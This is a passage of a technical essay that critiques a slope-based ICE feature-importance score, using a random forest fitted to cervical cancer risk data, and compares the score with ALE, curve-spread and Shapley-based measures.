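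| Age | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Number of partners | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Molluscum contagiosum and pelvic inflammatory disease have much higher heterogeneity than age, but about the same non-linearity. Yeh and Ngo take this as a sign that their score picks up effects that differ between patients.

Part of the contrast between age and the infections comes from a known bias in built-in importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, found that forest importance is unreliable when features differ in their scale or number of categories. *The revival of the Gini importance?* adds that the built-in version favours features with many possible split points and categories that occur often, which puts a rare yes-or-no infection at a disadvantage in both respects. In an example in the scikit-learn documentation, built-in importance ranks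 a column of random numbers among the most important features. Permutation importance doesn't share this bias, and it still gives age 13.3 and each of the three infections 0.0. The disagreement with ICE feature impact therefore remains without the bias, and the explanation has to come from the impact scores.

### A change of one percentage point

In the earlier version of the work, Gerelt-Od and colleagues report that the hepatitis B column contains 0 for 752 patients, 0.001 for 105 patients whose answers were missing, and 1 for a single patient. They note that the very small gap between 0 and 0.001 ends up "magnifying the impact of this feature", but they treat this as a success because the score draws attention to a feature that an analyst might otherwise discard.

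The published score makes it possible to work out how much the predictions actually change.

1. Of the 753 patients who answered, one had hepatitis B, so the mean is 1/753, or 0.00133 before rounding. The grid is 0, 0.00133 and 1.
2. The column's standard deviation is 0.0341. Dividing the score of 0.13 by this gives a mean absolute slope of 3.8.
3. Each curve has two slopes, so their absolute values add up to 7.6 on average.
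4. If all of that comes from the first gap, the average change in predicted probability is 7.6 × 0.00133 = 0.010.

The forest's predictions thus change by about one percentage point when the hepatitis B entry goes from "no" to the value that stands for a missing answer. This estimate assumes that the published version filled in the column as the earlier one did. It also assumes that the second gap adds nothing, but this hardly matters. A probability can't change by more than 1, and even a change that large across the second gap would leave 0.009 for the first. If the filled-in value were exactly 0.001, the estimate would be 0.008.

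Age scores 0.08, below hepatitis B. Age has no missing entries and is recorded in whole years, so it has no tiny gaps between neighbouring values to magnify its slopes. Gerelt-Od and colleagues' plot for age shows predicted risk rising significantly for most women between 40 and 50. Their plot for hepatitis B looks flat, with a slight rise at the start of many curves.

In a forest of 500 trees, a change of one percentage point equals five trees switching their prediction from 0 to 1. Because of the gap, three trees switching for every patient would be enough to give hepatitis B a score of 0.077, almost the same as age's.

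The rare infections also have higher scores than ordinary yes-or-no features could have. If a column contains only 0 and 1, each curve has one slope, which can't exceed 1 when the model predicts a probability, so the score can't exceed the standard deviation. Genital herpes, like the three infections in the tables, has a single recorded case, so all four have a standard deviation of 0.034. Their scores run from 0.13 to 0.22, about four times or more the maximum for a complete column.

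These scores also reflect little about the infections themselves. On the three-value grid, only the step from 0.00133 to 1 leads to an actual diagnosis. Even if a diagnosis of hepatitis B raised every patient's predicted risk from 0% to 100%, this step would add only 0.017 to the score, whereas a missing answer that shifts the prediction by one percentage point adds 0.13.

The AIDS column also has 105 missing answers, but none of the 753 patients who answered had AIDS, so the mean is 0. Replacing the missing answers with the mean makes them identical to "no". The column then has only one value, so the forest can't split on it and its score is 0.00. If one of the 753 patients had had AIDS, the mean would have been slightly above 0, creating the same tiny gap as in the hepatitis B column.

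The two supplementary measures have the same problem because they use the same slopes. If the heterogeneity of 0.27 for molluscum contagiosum is converted in the same way as the score, the change in predicted risk varies between patients with a standard deviation of two or three percentage points, even though 0.27 looks large beside age's 0.11.

### Age at first intercourse

The feature with the highest score, age at first intercourse, has the same fault. Seven patients gave no answer, and the mean for the other 851 is 16.9953. The recorded ages are all whole numbers, so filling in the mean adds a value only 0.0047 years, or less than two days, below 17. A change in prediction across this gap counts about 200 times as much as it would on an even grid.

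Two other features in the data are also whole numbers with some missing answers, but their means fall well away from any whole number.

| Feature | Mean of the answers | Gap to nearest whole number | Built-in importance | ICE feature impact, original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sexual partners | 2.528 | 0.472 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| Number of pregnancies | 2.276 | 0.276 | 10.0 | 0.03 |
| Age at first intercourse | 16.995 | 0.005 | 12.3 | 0.38 |

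The three features have similar importance, yet age at first intercourse scores more than ten times as high as the other two. This alone would not prove that the gap between neighbouring values is responsible, because the forest's predictions might change more strongly with that feature. The published non-linearity value confirms that the gap is responsible.

The recorded ages run from 10 to 32. With the mean included, the grid has at most 24 values, so each curve has at most 23 slopes. The feature's standard deviation is 2.8, so the mean absolute slope is 0.38 / 2.8 = 0.136 per year, and the absolute values of 23 slopes add up to about 3.1. Non-linearity, the average standard deviation of the slopes along a curve, is 1.63, which is 4.3 times the score. With 23 slopes this ratio can't exceed √22, or 4.7, and a curve reaches that limit only if it is flat except at one step. A ratio of 4.3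 means that a single step, with a slope of about 2.8 per year, typically accounts for about nine tenths of a curve's total.

A probability can't change by 2.8 in a year, so the step has to be much narrower than a year. The only such gap in the grid is just below 17. Gerelt-Od and colleagues' histogram for this feature also suggests a narrow gap, because its values run up to about 40. Even if they had already multiplied the slopes by the standard deviation, whole-year gaps could not produce a value above 2.8.

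If the entire score came from the gap below 17, the average change in predicted probability there would be 3.1 × 0.0047, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the gap accounts for nine tenths of the score, the remaining tenth is 0.04, which is half of age's score.

The jump itself may reflect an ordinary effect of age. Suppose a tree separates patients who were under 17 from those who were 17 or older. The software places the threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data it is splitting. If the seven patients with missing answers fit better with the older group, the threshold is near 16.5, and the jump falls in a gap of almost a year. If they fit better with the younger group, the threshold is just below 17, and the same jump counts 200 times as much. There would be no gap between the mean and 17 if just one of the other 851 patients had given an age four years higher, because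 the mean would then have been exactly 17.

The two versions of Yeh and Ngo's work show how unstable such scores can be. Both fit a random forest to these data, and the forests' built-in importance values hardly differ.

| Feature | Built-in importance, earlier and published | ICE feature impact, earlier and published |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 17.6 and 17.8 | 1.3 and 3.4 |
| Age at first intercourse | 12.5 and 12.3 | 7.7 and 16.9 |
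| Hepatitis B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 15.5 and 5.7 |

Hepatitis B drops from second place to seventh on impact, and age at first intercourse climbs from sixth to first. Before rescaling, the score for hepatitis B is 1.80 in the earlier version and 0.13 in the published one. Some of this may come from differences in settings or code, so the estimate of one percentage point applies only to the published forest. But large swings between similar forests would be expected if the scores depend on how many thresholds happen to fall in a few tiny gaps.

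### Does the score find rare but influential features?

Yeh and Ngo's general argument is better than their example. A condition that affects few patients can't contribute much to accuracy over the whole data set, even if it changes the model's predictions a lot. Its permutation importance will be low because shuffling the column changes few rows. ICE curves show the prediction for every patient both with and without the condition, so a measure based on them could reveal a large effect even when the condition is rare.

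An earlier diagnosis of cancer is a good test. Eighteen of the 858 patients have one, and no entries are missing, so the grid is 0 and 1. The score is 0.02 and the feature's standard deviation is 0.143. Dividing the score by the standard deviation gives an average change in predicted risk of about 14 percentage points. Yeh and Ngo want to find this sort of feature, and the ICE curves do show its effect. But it ranks only about 21st out of 32 by score, level with the number of sexual partners and far below hepatitis B, which changes the predicted risk by about one percentage point.

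Their finding that the forest's predictions change when answers are missing still holds, and it could matter in practice. A hospital would probably not want a patient's predicted cancer risk to depend on whether she was willing to discuss sexually transmitted infections. The effect may also be larger than one point. Every infection column has 105 missing answers, almost certainly from the same patients, so a refusal can be inferred from any of these columns, and changing one column at a time shows only part of the total effect.

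Six of the infections have between one and four recorded cases. The same calculation as for hepatitis B gives a change of between 1.0 and 1.7 points for each, or about 8 points in total if the changes add up. Suppose the data instead had one column for "declined to answer", with 1 for the 105 patients who declined and 0 for everyone else. Its standard deviation would be 0.33, and a change of 8 points would give a score of about 0.026, which is worth knowing about but is a third of the score for age.

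The low correlation between impact and built-in importance also depends heavily on these six columns. In Yeh and Ngo's published table, the correlation is 0.36 across all 32 features, as they report, and 0.61 without the six. Removing features on which the two measures disagree will always raise the correlation, but the reason for removing these six is the width of the gap between neighbouring values, which one can check without looking at either measure. Impact and importance can still differ considerably at a correlation of 0.61, but that figure doesn't support Yeh and Ngo's description of them as "uncorrelated", and even 0.36 hardly supports it.

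### Rare diagnoses and the standard deviation

In a complete yes-or-no column, multiplying by the standard deviation lowers the score of a rare diagnosis. But if the analyst fills missing entries with the mean, the rarest diagnoses get the highest scores. The gap between 0 and the mean equals the share p of patients with the diagnosis, so dividing by the gap multiplies the slope by 1/p. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to √p, so the contribution of the step from 0 to the mean grows in proportion to 1/√p.

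The table compares a 10-point change in predicted risk from a diagnosis, in a column with no missing values, with a 1-point change from a missing answer. For simplicity, we assume that few answers are missing and that the second curve is flat from the mean to 1.

| Share with the diagnosis | Standard deviation | Score: diagnosis adds 10 points | Score: missing answer adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
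| 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.158 |

When the diagnosis is common, the larger effect correctly gets the higher score. At a share of 1%, the smaller effect scores higher, and at 0.1% its score is about 50 times that of the larger effect.

Removing the tiny gap would fix the last column but not the one before it, because an effect of 10 points would still score 0.050 or 0.003 depending on how common the diagnosis is. Statisticians have long had similar doubts about standardised regression coefficients. In *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, Gelman and Pardoe list the usual criticisms, including that these coefficients depend on how much the inputs vary in the sample and have no inherent meaning for categories. For a yes-or-no input, their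 own measure is the average difference in predictions between 0 and 1. An analyst could report the average absolute difference alongside the score. For an earlier cancer diagnosis it would be 0.14, and a reader could see from the two numbers that the effect is large and the diagnosis rare.

### Evenly spaced grids and other remedies

An evenly spaced grid prevents narrow gaps between feature values from magnifying the slopes. Gerelt-Od and colleagues suggested such a grid in their l-ICE method, mainly to save computation, but it would also have changed their results. On an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, the one-point change for hepatitis B would contribute 0.010 × 0.034, or about 0.0003, to the score. The diagnosis itself could contribute at most 0.034.

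The same correction is possible without calculating any new predictions. Instead of a plain average of the absolute slopes, take an average in which each slope counts in proportion to its gap. The gaps then cancel out. With Δₖ for the change in prediction across gap dₖ,

Σₖ dₖ·|Δₖ / dₖ| / Σₖ dₖ = Σₖ |Δₖ| / (feature's range)

This is the total movement divided by the range, as on an even grid. In the example at the start of this section, the jump of 5 gives 2.5 whether it falls in a gap of 0.02 or 0.001.

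Gelman and Pardoe use this kind of weighting for a similar reason, since slope estimates may be unstable when the two input values are close together. They divide the average change in the outcome by the average change in the input, using many pairs of input values, not only neighbouring ones. Their version for numerical inputs keeps the signs, but the software package Predcomps also calculates an absolute version, according to its page *As Compared With the Paper*.

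When a feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, scikit-learn uses those values as the grid. Hepatitis B has three and age at first intercourse has at most 24, so both tiny gaps would remain. An analyst can avoid this by setting the grid with the *custom_values* option, introduced in version 1.7.

Even spacing has its own drawbacks, particularly when a feature has a few extreme values. Suppose 1,000 people have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and every curve is flat except for a jump of 5. The mean absolute slope is 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.89, and the score is 1.44. Now add one person with a value of 100 and assume that the curves stay flat beyond 10. The range becomes ten times as wide, and the mean absolute slope falls to 0.05. The standard deviation rises only to 4.16, so the score falls by 85%, to 0.21. On a grid of distinct values, the mean absolute slope would have stayed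 at 0.5 and the score would have risen to 2.08.

Extreme values also determine where most of an evenly spaced grid lies. In the cervical data, patients' years of hormonal contraceptive use range from 0 to 30, but three quarters of those who answered reported three years or less. Nine tenths of an evenly spaced grid would cover durations above three years. Cutting off the ends of the range, as scikit-learn does when it spaces the points itself, reduces both problems but leaves out the model's behaviour for patients with the most extreme values.

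For yes-or-no features, the simplest solution is to use only 0 and 1 as the grid and record missing answers in a separate column. For counts and ages, the analyst can leave the filled-in mean out of the grid, or round it to a whole number before training the model. Merging values that are almost equal also works, but the analyst has to choose a minimum gap. If no gap is narrower than a tenth of a standard deviation, a jump of J can add at most 10·J/n to a curve's contribution to the score, where n is the number of grid steps. With 20 steps, that is half of J.

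Other measures don't divide by the gap between neighbouring values. Palar and colleagues use the spread of the predictions along each curve. Scholbeck and colleagues choose a step and report how much the prediction changes when each observation's feature value moves by that step. A large enough step will often cross a jump in a tree-based model, and the result doesn't depend on how close together the other observations' values are.

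The analyst still has to choose the step, and Scholbeck and colleagues say it should follow from the question and the feature's units. A natural step for body weight is 1 if the weight is in kilograms and 1,000 if it is in grams. They also mention using one standard deviation. That could suit age, where it is about eight and a half years, but it would make no sense for hepatitis B, where it would be 0.034 of a diagnosis.

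## Slopes measured at unrealistic feature values

Each ICE curve passes through one real observation. Every other point on it is a phantom observation, and some of these describe people who could not exist. Yeh and Ngo give the example of a nine-year-old's health record with the age changed to 70 and nothing else changed. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that testing a pregnancy feature this way requires predictions for pregnant men. The model still returns predictions for such rows, and the slopes between them go into the score.

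The problem grows with the correlation between features. If a feature is independent of the others, the made-up rows used to draw its ICE curves are as plausible as the real rows. In the depression trial, switching a patient's treatment gives a row that could easily have occurred, and Goldstein and colleagues read it as a prediction of how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. But a child's age is correlated with height, schooling and medical history, so most points on the age curve combine feature values that no real child comes close to having.

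### Curves that rise where there are no data

Goldstein and colleagues constructed a simulation with a region that contains no data at all. The outcome is

y = 10·x1², plus 1 when x2 is above zero, plus a little noise

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to 1,000 observations of two features, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, and drew the ICE curves for x1. The observations fall evenly into three of the four quadrants, and none has both features above zero. Observations with x2 above zero therefore all have negative x1, but their curves continue into positive x1 and rise there, roughly in proportion to x1².

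This is extrapolation, or predicting outside the region that the training data cover. A tree assigns every input to one of its final groups, and every group contains some training rows, so an input from the empty quadrant gets its prediction from rows in a neighbouring quadrant. Here the forest's predictions seem to come mostly from rows with a similar x1 and a negative x2.

The plain score gives these slopes the same weight as any others. On an evenly spaced grid, a sixth of all the slopes lie in the empty quadrant, because a third of the observations have x2 above zero and half of each curve lies to the right of zero. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore get different scores. The mean absolute slope is 10 if the model reproduces 10·x1² everywhere, 8.3 if it is instead flat in the empty quadrant, and 11.7 if it is twice as steep there.

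Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at the observation's real feature value, which shows where the data end. In their diabetes model, the dots showed that the predicted effect of thick skin folds on younger people was an extrapolation, like the upturn in the pH curves for low-alcohol wines. The score has no such marker, so a reader who sees only the number 10 can't tell whether a sixth of it or most of it comes from inputs that never occur.

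In the simulation, the forest's extrapolation happens to match the formula. Hooker and Mentch describe a case where it doesn't. They generated 200 points with two strongly correlated features and an outcome equal to x1 plus noise, so x2 has no effect. A random forest reproduced this relationship fairly well within the data, but outside the data its predictions also changed with x2.

Suppose an observation has both features at 0.1, and we raise x2 to 0.9. No training rows combine a low x1 with a high x2. Some trees will group this artificial observation with rows where both features are low and predict about 0.1, while others will group it with rows where both are high and predict about 0.9. If the trees split evenly, the forest predicts 0.5. The ICE curve for x2 then rises by 0.4, so x2 gets a substantial score even though it is irrelevant.

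For neural networks, Hooker and Mentch found that predictions outside the data varied widely from one fitted network to the next. In an ICE score for a single network, these fluctuations raise the score, as any other noise does.

A model can predict new data accurately and still extrapolate badly, because the new data come from the same region as the training data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to the Boston house prices. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. But when they shuffled the column for land zoned for large lots, the squared error rose by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72.

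SHAP also mixes feature values from different rows, and its calculation for the same regression produced a prediction of about minus one million dollars for a tract with a median price of $8,800. A random forest fitted to the same data was affected much less. Its predictions are averages of prices in the training data, so they stay within the range of those prices whatever the input.

### Weighting each slope by its distance from the data

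Yeh and Ngo call the weighted version of their score "in-distribution" ICE feature impact. It gives less weight to slopes far from the observation's real feature value. With sᵢₖ for the slope of person i's curve between x[k − 1] and x[k], and xᵢ for that person's real value, the formula is

weighted score = σ × Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ·|sᵢₖ| / Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ

wᵢₖ = λ^(|x[k] − xᵢ| / σ)

Each slope's weight is λ raised to the power of its distance from the real value, measured in standard deviations. The analyst chooses λ, which is above 0 and at most 1. With λ = 0.75, a slope that ends at the real value has a weight of 1. The weight is 0.75 at one standard deviation, 0.56 at two and 0.42 at three.

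Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a person's real value is 0. The slopes of the steps ending at 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 10. Their plain average is 4. With λ = 0.75, the weighted average is (0.75 × 1 + 0.56 × 1 + 0.42 × 10) / (0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42), or about 3.2. With λ = 0.1, it is 1.08, so the steep step has almost no effect on the average.

At λ = 1 every weight is 1, which returns the plain score. As λ approaches zero, only the step just below each person's observed value counts, because the formula measures distance from the upper end of the step. The score then comes close to an average of absolute derivatives at the observed values. People with the lowest value on the grid have no step below them and drop out.

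A yes-or-no feature has only one step, which ends at 1, so patients with a value of 1 get more weight than the rest. For an earlier cancer diagnosis at λ = 0.75, the 18 patients who had one each get a weight of 1, and the other 840 each get 0.13. The 18 are 2% of the patients but have 14% of the total weight. At λ = 0.1, they determine practically the whole score.

The earlier version by Gerelt-Od and colleagues used a weight that decreases linearly with distance, and included λ to keep the weights of the most distant phantoms above zero. The exponential weight has no such floor, but it falls slowly at λ = 0.75. The standard deviation of age in the cervical data is about eight and a half years, so changing an age from 9 to 70 moves it about seven standard deviations. The resulting phantom would still have about an eighth of the weight of a real observation.

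### A correlation of 0.99

On the cervical data, the weighted score with λ = 0.75 has a correlation of 0.99 with the plain score across the 32 features, so the two versions rank the features in nearly the same order. Individual scores can still change noticeably. When each version's scores are rescaled to total 100, age falls from 3.4 in the plain version to 2.6 in the weighted one, almost a quarter, but stays in eleventh place.

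The correlation shows only that this weight, at this value of λ, changes the scores little. Unrealistic inputs may still have a large influence on the plain score, because the two scores will be similar whenever the weight barely reduces that influence.

The weight also does not correct the largest distortion in these data. For a patient without hepatitis B, the step from 0 to the filled-in mean of 0.00133 covers 0.04 standard deviations and keeps 99% of its weight. The step to an actual diagnosis covers 29 standard deviations and keeps about 0.02%. The weighting therefore gives far more weight to the tiny step that inflated the score. The rescaled score rises from 5.7 to 6.3 for hepatitis B and from 9.8 to 10.8 for molluscum contagiosum.

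### Near in one feature, far from the data

A more basic weakness is that the weight depends only on how far the changed feature moves, which is a poor guide to whether the whole row is plausible. Adding ten years to a 40-year-old's age usually gives a believable patient, while adding ten years to a newborn's age does not, but both changes get the same weight.

In the empty-quadrant simulation, moving x1 across zero is realistic for observations with x2 below zero, because the data cover both sides, but for observations with x2 above zero the same move leads into the empty quadrant. The table shows how much of the total weight each kind of move receives on an evenly spaced grid.

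| λ | Slopes in the empty quadrant | Realistic slopes across zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% |

The ratio between the columns stays at about one to two because both moves get the same weight. At λ = 0.75, the empty quadrant keeps most of its influence. A λ small enough to remove that influence also removes the realistic slopes, along with the information about how predictions change over longer distances.

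Yeh and Ngo reply that σ in the weight can be an estimate of how much the feature varies among observations with similar values of the other features, instead of the feature's overall standard deviation. They cite a neural-network method for estimating it. If age has a standard deviation of about one year among children with a given health record, 70 is about 61 standard deviations from 9, and the weight falls from an eighth to about one in forty million.

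In the simulation, x1 has a standard deviation of 0.29 when x2 is above zero and 0.58 when x2 is below zero. Using these standard deviations reduces the empty quadrant's share from 14% to 10% at λ = 0.75, and from 4% to 1.4% at λ = 0.1. But the standard deviation only roughly describes where the data lie. If a feature is near 0 or near 10 among similar people but never in between, its standard deviation is large. For a person near 0, the impossible value of 5 then gets a higher weight than the realistic values near 10.

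Yeh and Ngo's plain score needs only a fitted model and a table of data, but the conditional estimate also needs a second model of how the features depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch make the same point about drawing ICE curves only over plausible ranges. They could do this in their simulation because they had chosen the feature distribution themselves.

### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) presents accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that avoids most extrapolation without a second model.

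1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of observations.
2. For each observation, predict the outcome with the feature at the lower and the upper end of its own interval, leaving the other features alone.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval onwards, and plot the running total.

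No observation moves further than the width of its interval, so the phantoms stay close to real rows as long as the intervals are narrow. In the empty-quadrant simulation, observations with x2 above zero contribute differences only for negative values of x1, so the model's predictions in the empty quadrant have practically no effect on the result. The method also needs only two predictions per observation, however many intervals there are, while a PDP with 50 grid values needs 50.

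Taking differences within rows is essential because subtracting two predictions for the same row removes the contribution of x2, provided the features don't interact. Averaging the predictions of the observations in each interval also avoids extrapolation, but if x1 and x2 rise together, that average rises with x1 even when only x2 affects the prediction.

Apley tested ALE on 200 observations with two nearly equal features and an outcome of x1 + x2². The ALE plots for a large decision tree were close to the true straight line and parabola, while the PDPs were badly off. In a second test, Apley fitted neural networks to 50 data sets generated from the same formula with added noise. The ALE curves were close to the true ones every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

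However, ALE averages signed differences, so opposite effects cancel as they do in a PDP. For x2 in the three-variable function, each interval contains about as many slopes of +5 as −5, so the ALE plot is flat. An analyst can instead get a score by averaging the absolute values of people's local slopes. This score is 5 for x2. For x1 in the empty-quadrant simulation, it is 10 regardless of how the model extrapolates.

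Borgonovo and colleagues propose an index similar to this score. It averages squared slopes across the ALE intervals and multiplies the result by the ratio of the feature's variance to the outcome's variance. The square root of the index resembles ICE feature impact, except that it uses squared slopes instead of absolute ones and is measured in standard deviations of the outcome. They caution that the index depends on the choice of intervals, as any average of squared slopes does when the model's predictions change in jumps.

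Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, keep individual differences in another way. They join the local differences of similar observations from one interval to the next, instead of averaging within each interval, and use the variance of the resulting curves as the score, so opposite effects don't cancel. In a test with neural networks and two strongly correlated features, relative to their size, permutation and Shapley scores varied two to four times as much between repeated samples as the ALE scores did.

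### Following the model or the data

Slopes at unrealistic inputs are errors if the score is supposed to describe the process that generated the data, but not if it is supposed to describe the model. In Hooker and Mentch's example, the forest's predictions change with x2 in the corners without data, even though x2 has no effect in the process itself.

Hooker and Mentch conclude that analysts should stop changing one feature at a time in a fitted model when features depend on one another. Their alternatives include drawing new values that are plausible given the other features, and removing a feature and refitting the model. In their main simulation, ten features have known coefficients, and two of them, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other features with the same coefficient. The alternatives removed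 that inflation but ranked x1 and x2 lower than their coefficients suggest, because each can largely substitute for the other.

Zhu and Apley consider this understatement just as worrying as extrapolation. In a linear model with standardised features, a feature with coefficient b and a correlation of ρ with one other feature has a conditional importance proportional to b²·(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, a coefficient of 1 gives 0.19. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 gives 0.25, so it ranks higher even though changing it by one unit moves the prediction half as much.

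The same disagreement affects how to judge the index of squared slopes. Borgonovo and colleagues tested it on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature function. Despite the correlation of 0.9, the index gave x1 and x2 the same importance as the three independent features with equal coefficients. This is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard, but under the conditional benchmark that Borgonovo and colleagues use, x1 should score 0.03 and each of the three independent features 0.18.

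In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two kinds of Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, and argue that neither is right in general. The interventional kind ignores correlations between features when changing them, as ICE curves do, while the observational kind accounts for them. The two agree when features are independent.

They argue for following the model with the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values than by observational values. Observational values give some of the credit to correlated features that the model may not use, and changing those features does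 not help an applicant.

Their example of when to follow the data is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. But a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

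Yeh and Ngo borrow the phrase and describe their weighted score as more "true to the data", which is only partly right. If a model ignores a feature, all the ICE curves for that feature are flat, and the score is zero whatever the weights. The weighted score therefore can't give credit to any of the genes that the lasso left out. Like ALE, it measures the model's behavior mainly where data lie, but it doesn't change which features can receive credit.

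*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values is often the most consequential one in such an analysis. It reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. It also lists a compromise that changes features independently but stays within the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

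Whether ICE feature impact includes the far ends of the curves in its average should depend on how the score will be used. A hospital may want to include them, because a clerk could type 90 instead of 9 and the model would still return a prediction. They are also relevant when people might start to change one feature without changing the others it used to move with. A researcher who wants to learn how age relates to disease should leave them out.

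An analyst can check how much the choice matters by calculating the average absolute slope within ALE intervals alongside the plain mean absolute slope. This requires two more predictions per observation. If the two values are close, the far ends of the curves probably make little difference for that feature. If the plain value is much higher, the reason may be extrapolation, or it may be that most people have feature values where the curve is flat, as in the example with 95 of 100 patients at x = 2. Marking the real values on an ICE plot helps to distinguish these two explanations.

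## Measuring how far each curve moves instead of how steep it is

Slopes become very large where two feature values nearly coincide, because the formula divides by the gap between them. Palar and colleagues avoid this division. They take the standard deviation of the predictions along each ICE curve, which we can call the curve's spread, and average the spreads over all the curves:

spread of curve i = √( Σₖ (ŷᵢ[k] − ȳᵢ)² / (K − 1) )

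mean curve spread = (1/n) × Σᵢ (spread of curve i)

Here K is the number of grid values and ȳᵢ is the average of person i's K predictions. The result is in the units of the prediction, like ICE feature impact, but it doesn't need scaling by the feature's standard deviation, because recording a height in centimetres instead of metres relabels the grid without changing any prediction. Both measures use the same n × K predictions, so an analyst with the ICE curves can calculate either.

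The three people from the earlier worked example show where the two measures differ.

| Person | Predictions | Mean absolute slope | Curve spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 14 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10, 9, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10, 13, 10 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.58 |

The grid values have a standard deviation of 1, so the slopes need no scaling here. On a straight curve with slope b, the standard deviation of the predictions is |b| times that of the grid values, so the measures agree for A and B. C's curve rises by 3 and falls by 3. The average absolute slope includes both movements in full, but the predictions never differ by more than 3.

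The spread doesn't show whether a curve rises or falls. B's predictions fall, but a curve that rose through 8, 9, 10 would have the same spread. The spread also ignores the order of the predictions. A curve that is 0 for the first five grid values and 1 for the next five has the same spread as one that alternates between 0 and 1 across all ten, although the second has nine times as much total movement.

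### From the PDP to the individual curves

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, used the standard deviation of a feature's PDP as its importance score, because a feature with a flat PDP probably has little influence on the predictions. They tested the score on data from y = 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact PDPs are straight lines, so the ratio of the standard deviations should be 5/3, or 1.67, and the estimated ratio was 1.65. In a boosted-tree model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the score ranked features much as the model's built-in measure did, with neighbourhood and living area swapping places near the top.

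Opposite effects cancel in a PDP, so the measure has the same problem. The average over ICE curves is several years older than the paper by Palar and colleagues, which presents it as a new solution. Greenwell and Boehmke (2020), in *Variable Importance Plots*, describe it as an option in their R package, vip, and think it "probably safest" to use ICE curves every time. A September 2018 version of vip already had a function for it (RDocumentation, 2018). Palar and colleagues add a proof that relates the two measures, two ways to describe how the curves differ, and tests on engineering problems.

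### Narrow gaps and the choice of grid

In the cervical data, the forest's predictions changed by about one percentage point between "no" and the value that stood for a missing hepatitis B answer. Because those two values are very close together, the slope score was 0.13. If the grid contains each value as often as it occurs among the patients, about 12% of the grid lies beyond the gap, and the mean curve spread is about 0.003. An earlier cancer diagnosis, which changes predicted risk by about 14 points, scores 0.02 on both measures. Hepatitis B therefore drops from more than six times the score of the cancer diagnosis to about a sixth of it.

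The spread depends on the size and position of the jump, but no longer on the width of the gap. If a share q of the grid values lies beyond a jump of size J, the spread is J·√(q(1 − q)), apart from a small correction for dividing by K − 1. The table compares this spread with ICE feature impact for a jump of 1 on an evenly spaced grid.

| Share of grid values beyond the jump | Curve spread | ICE feature impact |
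|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A model that treats only the richest 3% differently would get a lower score for income than one that splits the population in half, even if the prediction jumps by the same amount in both.

The grid therefore still affects the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with feature values between 0 and 10, placing the jump of 5 at the value 5 gives a spread of 2.5. If one person with a value of 100 joins the data and the analyst spaces the grid evenly from 0 to 100, 5% of the grid lies below the jump. The spread then falls by 56% to 1.1, compared with a fall of 85% for ICE feature impact. Palar and colleagues define the grid as a sample from the feature's distribution, so one extreme value would make almost no difference.

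For yes-or-no features, the result depends heavily on how the spread is calculated. Suppose a diagnosis raises every patient's predicted risk by 0.4 and one patient in a hundred has it. Weighting the two grid values by the number of patients with each gives a spread of 0.04, while counting each value once gives 0.28. According to RDocumentation's *vi_ice*, the vip function by default uses a quarter of the range for categorical features, which gives 0.10. A ranking that mixes diagnoses with continuous measurements could change considerably depending on which calculation the software uses.

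### Steps and turning points

Palar and colleagues calculated several measures for the three-variable function, in which x3 determines whether x2 raises or lowers the output. The last two rows of the table are exact calculations for comparison.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PDP | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mean curve spread | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Standard deviation of the curve spreads | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |
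| Total Sobol' index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
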